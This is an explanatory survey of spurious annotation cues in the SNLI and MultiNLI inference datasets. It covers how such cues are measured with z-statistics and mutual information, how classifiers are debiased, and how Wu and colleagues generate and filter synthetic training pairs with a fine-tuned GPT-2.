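# Filtered synthetic data for reducing spurious cues in natural language inference training sets

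## Natural language inference datasets and the cues that give away their labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use it to test how well a system handles sentence meaning, and they train classifiers for it on hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs. In the best-known training sets, the hypotheses contain words and patterns that give away the label, so a classifier can score well while making little use of the premise. One remedy is filtered synthetic data, in which a language model writes new labelled pairs, filters discard those with doubtful labels or tell-tale patterns, and a classifier trains on what remains. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) built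 a complete pipeline of this kind for the two corpora that most NLI research relies on.

### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The instructions for the people who wrote its hypotheses include one example of each label, all for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, since it must be true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

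The contradiction label depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, "a boat sank in the Pacific" does not contradict "a boat sank in the Atlantic", because there may have been two boats. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by using photo captions as premises. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, read captions from the Flickr30k collection. For each caption, without seeing the photo, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers then chose a label, and a pair kept its label only if at least three of the five people involved agreed. About 2% of these pairs failed that test. Without them, SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs.

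Captions are short and concrete, which limits what models can learn from SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore built a similar dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), with premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Its 392,702 training pairs come from five of the genres: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. Wu and colleagues list 382,702, which looks like a misprint. The other five genres, which include fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission, appear only in the development and test data. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from the training genres and a "mismatched" one from the rest.

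### What the hypotheses give away

In both corpora, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they already knew, and people who repeat such a task many times fall back on habits. Dividing the size of each corpus by its number of workers gives an average of about 75 premises per worker for SNLI and more than 370 for MultiNLI, which had 387 workers.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced crowd workers' habits in writing hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker dropped most of the detail and wrote that there are "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction uses the word "not". Across the corpus, general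 words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, purpose clauses and modifiers such as "tall" or "sad" with neutral, and "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. "Sleeping" is also associated with contradiction, because it is incompatible with nearly anything else a person in a photo might be doing.

Some of these cues probably come from the instructions given to the crowd workers. In the SNLI instructions, the entailment example contains the words "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, while the neutral example adds a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the examples primed the workers to write similar sentences.

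A single phrase can reliably predict the label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word sequences in the SNLI training set. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always under the label contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, and 86% of those are contradictions. Conversely, entailments that contain a negation word are rare, making up only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in the MultiNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). But even the most predictive words appear in a small share of each corpus, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different habits, so banning a short list of words would miss most of the problem.

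A cue is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine the relation between premise and hypothesis. Researchers mostly call cues "annotation artifacts". A cue can be a word, but it can also be the length of the hypothesis. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly words), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

A cue can also depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. One such cue is lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the rule "if all the words occur in the premise, answer entailment" and only 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against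 the rule because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a classifier can fit those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

### Classifying without the premise

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on hypotheses without their premises to measure how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple tool that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where always choosing the most common label yields about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier in the same way and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development data.

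Poliak and colleagues also tested eight other datasets and found that writing hypotheses to a given label is a major source of cues, but evidently not the only one. In some of these datasets, people only labelled pairs that a program had assembled. In others, researchers had converted the annotations of a different task into sentence pairs. Across all ten datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, as one would expect if such writing produces cues. But on SPR, a converted dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. It also beat the best published system on SPR, which used the premises too.

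Newer classifiers can still predict many SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. In December 2025 Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained language model, on the corpus twice. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, where chance is about 33%. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72% from the hypotheses with BERT, a larger pretrained model, and more on hypotheses that language models had written. ELECTRA-Small also did worse than fastText did in 2018, which is a little odd. A hypothesis-only score depends on the classifier as well as the data, so it is best read as a lower bound on how well the hypotheses predict the labels. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures on which two 27-billion-parameter models, without the premises, scored only 21 to 29 on the F1 measure, below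 the 33 of random guessing. That is a good sign, though another classifier might still find cues that these two missed.

The hypothesis-only score of 61.6% on SNLI shows that a shortcut exists, but not which models use it. Román Jaimes seems to go too far in arguing that this score should replace chance as the baseline because any accuracy below it probably rests on cues. A classifier may get an easy item right by comparing the two sentences. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gives more direct evidence, from a test that paired hypotheses with premises that carried no useful information. The accuracy of RoBERTa, another pretrained model, still differed by 23.3 points between hypotheses with cues and hypotheses without, so it must have been using something in the hypothesis.

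### Test sets on which the cues fail

An ordinary test set has the same cues as its training set, so a classifier can score higher by using them. Researchers have therefore built other test sets to avoid this problem.

SNLI-hard consists of the SNLI test items that the fastText classifier of Gururangan and colleagues misclassified when given only the hypothesis. MNLI-hard consists of the equivalent subsets of MultiNLI matched and mismatched. On these items the cues are absent or point to the wrong label, so a classifier that relies on the cues can score below chance, as RoBERTa did on hard hypotheses with uninformative premises. A hard item may still contain a cue that fastText missed but a stronger classifier would pick up.

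HANS, the test set of McCoy and colleagues, targets the relation between the sentences. It has 30,000 items made from templates, 10,000 for each of three faulty rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
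- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because many of its items are hard to classify as either neutral or contradiction. The rule gives the right answer, entailment, for half of the items. A classifier that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and a model that scores near 50% may be getting nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other half wrong.

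Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) assembled a broader seven-part collection in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

| Part | Contents | Labels | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | SNLI-hard | all three | 3,200 |
| PI-SP | MultiNLI items whose surface patterns point to a wrong label | all three | 370 |
| IS-SD | HANS | entailment or not | 30,000 |
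| IS-CS | Items whose individual words, taken across both sentences, are strongly misleading | all three | 650 |
| LI-LI | Pairs that turn on synonyms, antonyms, or more general and more specific words | entailment, contradiction | 9,900 |
| LI-TS | MultiNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped | contradiction or not | 9,800 |
| ST | Stress tests with added word overlap, negation, length differences or spelling errors | all three | 9,800 for each of the first three, 31,000 for spelling |

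The swap test works because a premise and hypothesis that contradict each other still do when their order is reversed. The stress tests add irrelevant material, such as "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis, which should not change the label. Two of the suite's seven parts are SNLI-hard and HANS under other names, so a good average on the suite partly repeats the evidence from those two datasets.

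### Changing the objective or changing the data

There are broadly two ways to stop a classifier from learning cues. One leaves the training set alone and changes the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. The commonest method of this type is product of experts, which combines the main classifier with one that has access only to cues, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. For each training pair, let *p* be the main classifier's probabilities for the three labels and *b* those of the cue-only classifier. Training then compares the correct label with the combined prediction

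*p′* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*),

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling so that the three products sum to one.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the cue-only classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main classifier is undecided and gives each label one third, so *p′* equals *b*. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label) is about 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main classifier on its own, so the main classifier learns little from the pair. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is about 3.0, and training pushes the main classifier strongly towards features that explain the label. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes this method as down-weighting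 the examples that the cue-only model already predicts correctly. After training, the cue-only classifier is discarded and *p* is used alone.

The method requires deciding in advance which cues the second classifier should capture, and the choice affects which test sets improve. When Liu and colleagues chose word overlap, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its accuracy on PI-SP fell from 73.9% to 70.1%. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the method had a modest effect, lowering the classifier's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. Wu and colleagues gave log *b* an adjustable weight and added a second term to the cue-only classifier's loss, and they found the results very sensitive to both settings.

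The other approach changes the training set and leaves the classifier and its objective as they are, so that any later model can train on the improved data. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting the pairs that carry cues can create new ones. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue. Deletion also discards correct examples, such as entailments that replace "dog" with "animal". Because the individual pairs are correct and the problem is their proportions, Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing cues across labels to removing them. Balancing requires pairs that the corpora hardly contain, such as entailments with a negation, so people or a model must write them.

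Wu and colleagues use a language model to write new training pairs. They first choose features that should not predict a label, such as words, sentence length and overlap, and measure how strongly each one does so with a z-statistic, which gives the departure from chance in standard errors. They then train a generator on SNLI or MultiNLI and use it to write millions of pairs, each with an intended label. A label filter, which is an NLI classifier trained on the original corpus, discards pairs whose intended label it does not confirm with high confidence. A cue filter then checks the remaining pairs in batches and rejects any that contain a feature too closely tied to their label in the dataset built so far. They add the remaining pairs to the original corpus, which may also have been cue-filtered, train an ordinary classifier on the combined set, and test it on SNLI-hard, MNLI-hard, HANS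 and the seven-part suite. Because the method does not change the training objective, product of experts can be added at the training step. More recent pipelines, including Román Jaimes's, prompt a large general-purpose model to write or rewrite the examples and also use prompted models to check the labels. Román Jaimes used two models to check labels, one of which had also written the examples.

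## Measuring how strongly a feature predicts a label

Balancing cues across labels requires deciding which features count as cues and how to measure their imbalance. Wu and colleagues take both their definition of a cue and their measure of imbalance from *Competency Problems*, by Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021). Matt Gardner co-wrote both papers.

### The competency assumption

Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language understanding task, no feature should carry information about the label on its own. Among all examples that contain a given feature, each label should be equally common, which for NLI means one third each. They call a task that meets this condition a "competency problem". In such a task, only combinations of features carry information about the label.

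Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a reviewer can also write that a film was not amazing, or use the word sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know whether a system understands how language expresses sentiment. They think most researchers already share the intuition that single words should not decide the label in NLI, since few would expect "cat" or "sleeping" to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

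Real datasets violate the assumption, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how this happens. A person draws examples from an unbiased source. When an example has a certain feature but not the label the person expects, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws again. With two labels, the expected label makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with the feature. This share is 0.5 when *r* is 0, 0.56 when *r* is 0.2, and 1 when *r* is 1. People don't actually write hypotheses this way, but their habits produce similar results.

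The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the bias. It does reduce random variation, which makes smaller biases detectable. Hiring more annotators helps only where their habits differ, so it does little about a habit that the instructions give to everyone.

### The z-statistic

Suppose that *n* pairs contain a feature and that the feature has no bearing on the label. Each pair then has a given label with probability *p*₀, and the number of pairs with that label follows a binomial distribution with mean *np*₀ and variance *np*₀(1 − *p*₀). Dividing by *n* turns the number into a share, with mean *p*₀ and standard deviation √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*). This standard deviation is the standard error. The z-statistic is the distance between the observed share *p* and *p*₀, in standard errors:

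*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

With three balanced labels *p*₀ is 1/3, and the standard error is about 0.471/√*n*. The counts that Román Jaimes gives for SNLI allow three worked examples, all for the label contradiction:

- "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times with a share of 0.86. The standard error is 0.0077, so *z* = (0.86 − 0.333)/0.0077, or about 68. Wu and colleagues report 68.7 for the same bigram (two-word sequence).
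- "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times with a share of 1.00. The standard error is 0.0112 and *z* is about 60.
- "In the" occurs 33,127 times with a share of 0.42. The standard error is only 0.0026 and *z* is about 33.

All three are far beyond what chance could produce. Gardner and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01 divided by 28,000, the number of different words in SNLI, because testing that many words will produce some large values by chance. This gives a threshold of about *z* = 5.

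A high *z* is strong evidence that a tendency exists, but the tendency may be weak, because *z* also depends on the number of occurrences, *n*. If the share of a phrase's hypotheses that have the label is fixed, *z* rises with the square root of *n*, so a phrase that is four times as common has twice the *z*. Contradiction is 67 percentage points more common than chance among hypotheses with "nobody is" and only 9 points more common among those with "in the", yet the *z* for "in the" is more than half the *z* for "nobody is". If "in the" had occurred only 1,784 times, its *z* would be about 8. "Man is", which occurs 56,721 times, has a *z* of about 13 although only 36% of its hypotheses are contradictions. The largest *z* that a feature with *n* occurrences can have is √(2*n*), so a phrase that occurs 12 times cannot reach 5 even if it always has the same label.

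Gardner and colleagues argue that weak tendencies still matter because classifiers learn them. They gave ALBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI, one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for RoBERTa was 2.2 points.

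Common words such as "there" and "near" rank high for entailment, while "for" and "to" rank high for neutral. But the top 50 for contradiction must also include strong cues such as "nobody", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weak cues. Gardner and colleagues add that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

### Which features to measure

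The z-statistic applies to anything one can count. Wu and colleagues chose six types of feature.

| Feature | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Single words and bigrams, counted separately in premise and hypothesis | Vocabulary that gives away the label, such as "sleeping", "outside" or "tall" in the hypothesis |
| Length of the hypothesis | The tendency of entailed hypotheses to be short and neutral ones to be long |
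| Length of the hypothesis divided by that of the premise | Hypotheses that crowd workers made by cutting detail from the premise |
| Lexical overlap | The shortcut that a premise entails whatever repeats its words |
| The label that a hypothesis-only BERT classifier predicts | Combinations of cues within the hypothesis that no single word or length reveals |
| A null feature, present in every pair | An uneven split between the three labels |

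A cut-off turns a quantity such as overlap into a countable feature, for example "overlap above 0.8". In SNLI, that feature has a *z* of 123.3 for entailment, and the word "outside" in the hypothesis has 102.2. The hypothesis-only classifier's predictions have much higher values, between 422 and 436. If it predicts each of the three labels for about a third of the corpus, those values mean that it is right on roughly 80% of the pairs. That is more than the 72% that Proebsting and Poliak got from BERT, probably because Wu and colleagues' classifier had trained on the same pairs it was labelling.

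The null feature helps keep each label's share of the dataset close to *p*₀. Every pair has this feature, so the proportion of its pairs with a given label equals that label's share of the dataset. In a dataset of 500,000 pairs with 35% entailments, the null feature would have a *z* of 25 for entailment, and a filter that rejects pairs with high-*z* features would start rejecting entailment pairs.

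When the labels are unbalanced by design, *p*₀ has to change. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to about 5,000 statements of everyday knowledge, 22% of which experts had judged plausible. It set *p*₀ to each label's share of the dataset and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. If *p*₀ had been one half, a word that occurred 1,000 times with the same mix of labels as the whole dataset would have scored about 18 for "implausible".

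### Local mutual information and its logarithmic version

Other measures give frequency more or less weight. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(*p*(*l*|*w*)/*p*(*l*)), which compares a label's share among examples with word *w* to its share overall. Gardner and colleagues point out that this measure ranks words by their label share alone on a balanced dataset. Words that occur only once would then rank highest, so anyone using the measure has to choose an arbitrary minimum count.

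Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies the logarithm by the frequency with which the phrase and the label occur together:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log(*p*(*l*|*w*)/*p*(*l*))

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) uses LMI on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence, because the label share alone favours rare phrases. One of the top bigrams for refuted claims is "only ever". Of the claims that contain it, 86% are refuted in the training set and 82% in the development set. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) defines *p*(*w*, *l*) as the number of times the phrase occurs with the label, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases. There, LMI identified "barack obama" as a cue for fake headlines from before 2015, a correlation one would not expect to last.

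Román Jaimes found that LMI favours common phrases too much, and replaced the frequency with its logarithm:

LF-LMI(*w*, *l*) = log count(*w*, *l*) · log(*P*(*l*|*w*)/*P*(*l*))

The three SNLI bigrams rank differently under each measure. The LMI values use raw counts instead of probabilities, which does not affect the ranking. The *z* values and the last LF-LMI value are calculated from the published counts.

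| Bigram | Occurrences | Share of contradiction | *z* | LMI | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 0.86 | 68 | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 60 | 1,962 | 8.26 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 33 | 3,269 | 2.2 |

For a fixed share, LMI grows in proportion to a phrase's frequency, *z* grows with its square root, and LF-LMI grows only with its logarithm. LMI therefore ranks "in the" first for contradiction, with "on the" and "in a" close behind and "nobody is" sixth. LF-LMI ranks "nobody is" first, and every bigram in its top 15 has a share of at least 0.83. Its top 15 includes four negation phrases missing from the LMI list: "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no".

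The logarithm can also rank a real cue too low. "For a" occurs 7,685 times in SNLI hypotheses, 68% of them neutral, and its *z* of 63.6 for that label is the highest of any bigram in Wu and colleagues' table. "Tall human" occurs 587 times, almost always under neutral, and has a *z* of about 34. Yet LF-LMI ranks "tall human" first and leaves "for a" out of the top ten. "For a" may well introduce the statements of purpose that Gururangan and colleagues found typical of neutral hypotheses, though Román Jaimes treats it as noise.

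LF-LMI works well for picking a few strong cues and having a model rewrite examples that contain them, as Román Jaimes does. *z* is better for controlling a whole dataset because it has a known value under chance, which provides a natural threshold.

### Should every word be uninformative?

Under the competency assumption, every correlation between a word and a label is a defect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together very different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a negative word. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore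 much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show how hard full balance is to achieve. Each sentence has a subject, a plain or negated verb ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. Suppose 10% of both positive and negative sentences contain a negation. Negation then doesn't predict sentiment, but the adjective does, because 90% of positive sentences have a positive adjective and only 10% of negative ones do. For the adjective to be uninformative as well, half of all sentences would need a negation. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that complete balance is "vanishingly rare". Even in a balanced dataset, changing the adjective still reverses the sentiment, so balance doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. Eisenstein considers a correlation harmful when a feature predicts the label but changing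 the feature would not change the label, and argues that identifying such correlations requires knowledge of the task.

Words are easier to balance across labels in NLI than in film reviews, because one can keep the hypothesis and change the premise. "Nobody is in the pool" contradicts "A boy is swimming in the pool" and follows from "The pool is empty." A dataset can therefore contain "nobody" equally often under each label without odd sentences. A classifier can still use the word in a balanced dataset, but the word alone is not enough to predict the label. Gardner and colleagues also allow exceptions to their assumption. In a test on grammatical attachment, they note that some nearly deterministic word pairs are not artifacts, since "of" can attach to the verb "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases.

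*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) turns Eisenstein's distinction into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both and is irrelevant to the label. Negation in NLI is insufficient but often necessary. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding to a hefty sum, but no longer does if "not" is removed. Joshi and colleagues place lexical overlap in the same group as negation.

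They then tested balancing on each kind of feature. For an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses. For a necessary one, they separated pairs with overlap above 0.8 from pairs with overlap below 0.2. They made the three labels equally common within every group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. The punctuation made little difference to accuracy. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in training.

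The likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Joshi and colleagues also erased the information about overlap from the model's internal representations, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments fell sharply. Erasing the punctuation did little harm. For features like overlap and negation, the training set therefore needs many examples of the rare combinations as well as equal proportions.

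*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing single words does too little, while balancing every combination of words removes the information needed for the task. In its example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so single words are perfectly balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance word pairs, but the same problem returns with longer phrases. If one balances every combination up to the length of the longest text, the data contain nothing to learn.

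Wu and colleagues' list partly answers this argument because it includes bigrams, and the hypothesis-only classifier can pick up longer combinations. Balancing the listed features is also unlikely to remove the information the task requires in NLI, because the label depends on both sentences and only two of the features, overlap and the length ratio, compare them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different worry, about knowledge. Readers constantly rely on what is usually true, for instance that people are happy to receive a gift. A dataset in which half the recipients were unhappy would not teach a model this. They think a model should have such defaults for cases the text doesn't settle, though they agree it should not rely on social stereotypes. This matters for NLI because workers label pairs by what a reader would normally infer.

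Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Gardner and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a subset of SNLI that earlier researchers had built from pairs that were ambiguous to a model. Models trained on that subset had generalised better, and it contains far fewer words with a high *z* than a random sample of the same size. The two sets may differ in other ways, so this supports the claim but does not prove it.

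Schwartz and Stanovsky instead favor models that can decline to answer, learning from a few examples rather than large training sets, and training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor. The last proposal is similar to generating entailments that contain "nobody". Wu and colleagues describe all their features as independent of the task. This is reasonable for the length of a hypothesis but debatable for "not", and they do not distinguish between the two. In practice, their filter acts only on the features with the highest *z* for each label, so it reduces the correlations without requiring the complete balance that both Eisenstein and Schwartz and Stanovsky consider unattainable.

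## Training a language model to write examples, and checking their labels

Balancing the phrase "nobody is" across the three labels in SNLI would require about 3,600 new pairs containing it, half entailment and half neutral. Wu and colleagues sample pairs from the generator at random, rather than requesting them for each phrase, and use filters to select the useful ones. This works only if most of the pairs that pass the filters are labeled correctly, so they also add a term to the generator's training that ties each hypothesis to its label.

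### Premise first, then label, then hypothesis

The generator is GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019 that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. They wrote out each SNLI or MultiNLI pair as one sequence, with the premise *P* first, then the label *l*, then the hypothesis *H*. The probability of a whole example is a product of three factors:

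*p*(*P*, *l*, *H*) = *p*(*P*) · *p*(*l* | *P*) · *p*(*H* | *l*, *P*)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, summed over the corpus:

likelihood loss = −Σ [log *p*(*P*) + log *p*(*l* | *P*) + log *p*(*H* | *l*, *P*)]

To produce a new example, the trained model writes a premise, samples a label and then writes a hypothesis to fit both. In SNLI, annotators wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, so *p*(*l* | *P*) is close to one third for every premise. The label errors therefore arise when the model writes the hypothesis.

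In a preliminary study, Wu and colleagues also tried the orders hypothesis-label-premise and premise-hypothesis-label. Both did worse, but the paper gives no figures or reason. With the label last, the model would have to write a hypothesis without a label and then classify the pair, and GPT-2 is probably worse at this than a dedicated classifier. The order they kept also matches how the crowd workers wrote hypotheses, with the premise and label given, so the model is likely to reproduce the workers' habits too.

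Before GPT-2, Starc and Mladenić (2016), in *Constructing a Natural Language Inference Dataset using Generative Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to write SNLI hypotheses, but they took the premises and labels from the corpus. GPT-2 writes the premises as well, and some of them show traces of its earlier training on web text. One of its "captions" opens with an Associated Press dateline from Madison, Wisconsin, and another with "Shutterstock photo of". Other premises are very close to the corpus. One about a man called Muller and "pay-night disturbances" is nearly the same as a premise that Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, print as an original MultiNLI example.

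### Making the hypothesis improbable under a wrong label

Wu and colleagues report that a generator trained on the likelihood loss alone often gets the label wrong, but they don't give a rate. Starc and Mladenić checked their generators with an NLI classifier, whose predictions matched at most 64.2% of the intended labels. However, the classifier was only 81.3% accurate on the SNLI test set. The errors may also differ between labels. In *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), the generated hypotheses were fluent but stayed close to their premises, and the entailments generally looked better than the contradictions.

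A likely cause is that most words in a hypothesis depend on the premise and on grammar, and only one or two depend on the label. A model can therefore reach a fairly low loss while making little use of the label. Training also pairs each hypothesis only with its correct label, so the likelihood loss never directly penalises the model for giving that hypothesis a high probability under a different label.

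Wu and colleagues add such a penalty. They borrow it from *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which used it to discourage language models from repeating themselves. Without the penalty, and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in the model's output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The penalty adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss for each token the model should avoid, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended this to whole sentences by penalising every token in replies, taken from an NLI dataset, that contradict the earlier conversation.

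Wu and colleagues keep the sentence and change the label. For each training pair they replace the correct label *l* with a wrong one, *l′*, and penalise every token *H*ₜ of the hypothesis:

unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − *p*(*H*ₜ | *l′*, *P*, *H*₁ … *H*ₜ₋₁))

They add this to the likelihood loss with a weight of 0.5.

In this example, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", the correct label is entailment, and the wrong label is contradiction. The generator does not use the label yet, so each word has the same probability under both labels. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

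| Word | Probability | Likelihood loss, label "entailment" | Unlikelihood loss, label "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| are | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| animals | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| outdoors | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 6.32 | 1.55 |

The hypothesis adds 6.32 + 0.5 × 1.55, or about 7.1, to the total loss. To lower both columns at once, the generator has to use the label. If it raises the probability of "outdoors" to 0.60 under entailment, the likelihood loss for that word falls from 1.20 to 0.51. If it lowers the probability to 0.05 under contradiction, the unlikelihood loss falls from 0.36 to 0.05. Training on many such pairs should make the generator less likely to write a sentence that the premise entails after it has sampled the label "contradiction".

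More than half of the penalty in this example falls on "are", even though "are" is a reasonable word after "There" in a contradiction. This happens because, in the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive, the push against a token is proportional to the token's current probability, so it is strongest for predictable words. The likelihood loss on real contradictions that begin with "There are" raises the probability of "are" again, but it does much less to restore the probability of "outdoors" after this premise.

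Even so, the signals are mixed. Wu and colleagues had this problem in a later training stage that discourages cues, where penalising every token led to ungrammatical text, so they restricted the penalty to the tokens responsible for the cues. They kept the label-consistency penalty on every token of the hypothesis. They report no results for a generator trained without the label-consistency penalty, so its contribution to the final dataset is unclear.

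### Keeping the pairs that a classifier confirms

The label filter is RoBERTa-large, trained on the original corpus. A pair stays in the dataset only if the filter assigns the intended label a probability above 0.95.

Wu and colleagues drew 5 million samples from the SNLI generator and 4 million from the MultiNLI one. On a single Nvidia A100 GPU, training took around 24 hours and sampling roughly 35 hours for each dataset. The SNLI generator therefore produced about 40 examples a second.

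About 2.03 million of the 5 million SNLI samples, or 41%, passed. This figure is calculated from their ablation study, which compares training sets built with different steps left out. The set that combines the original corpus with all confirmed samples has 2.577 million pairs, of which 549,000 are original. That works out to about 34,000 pairs with a confirmed label for each of the 59 hours, not counting the time the classifier needed to check them.

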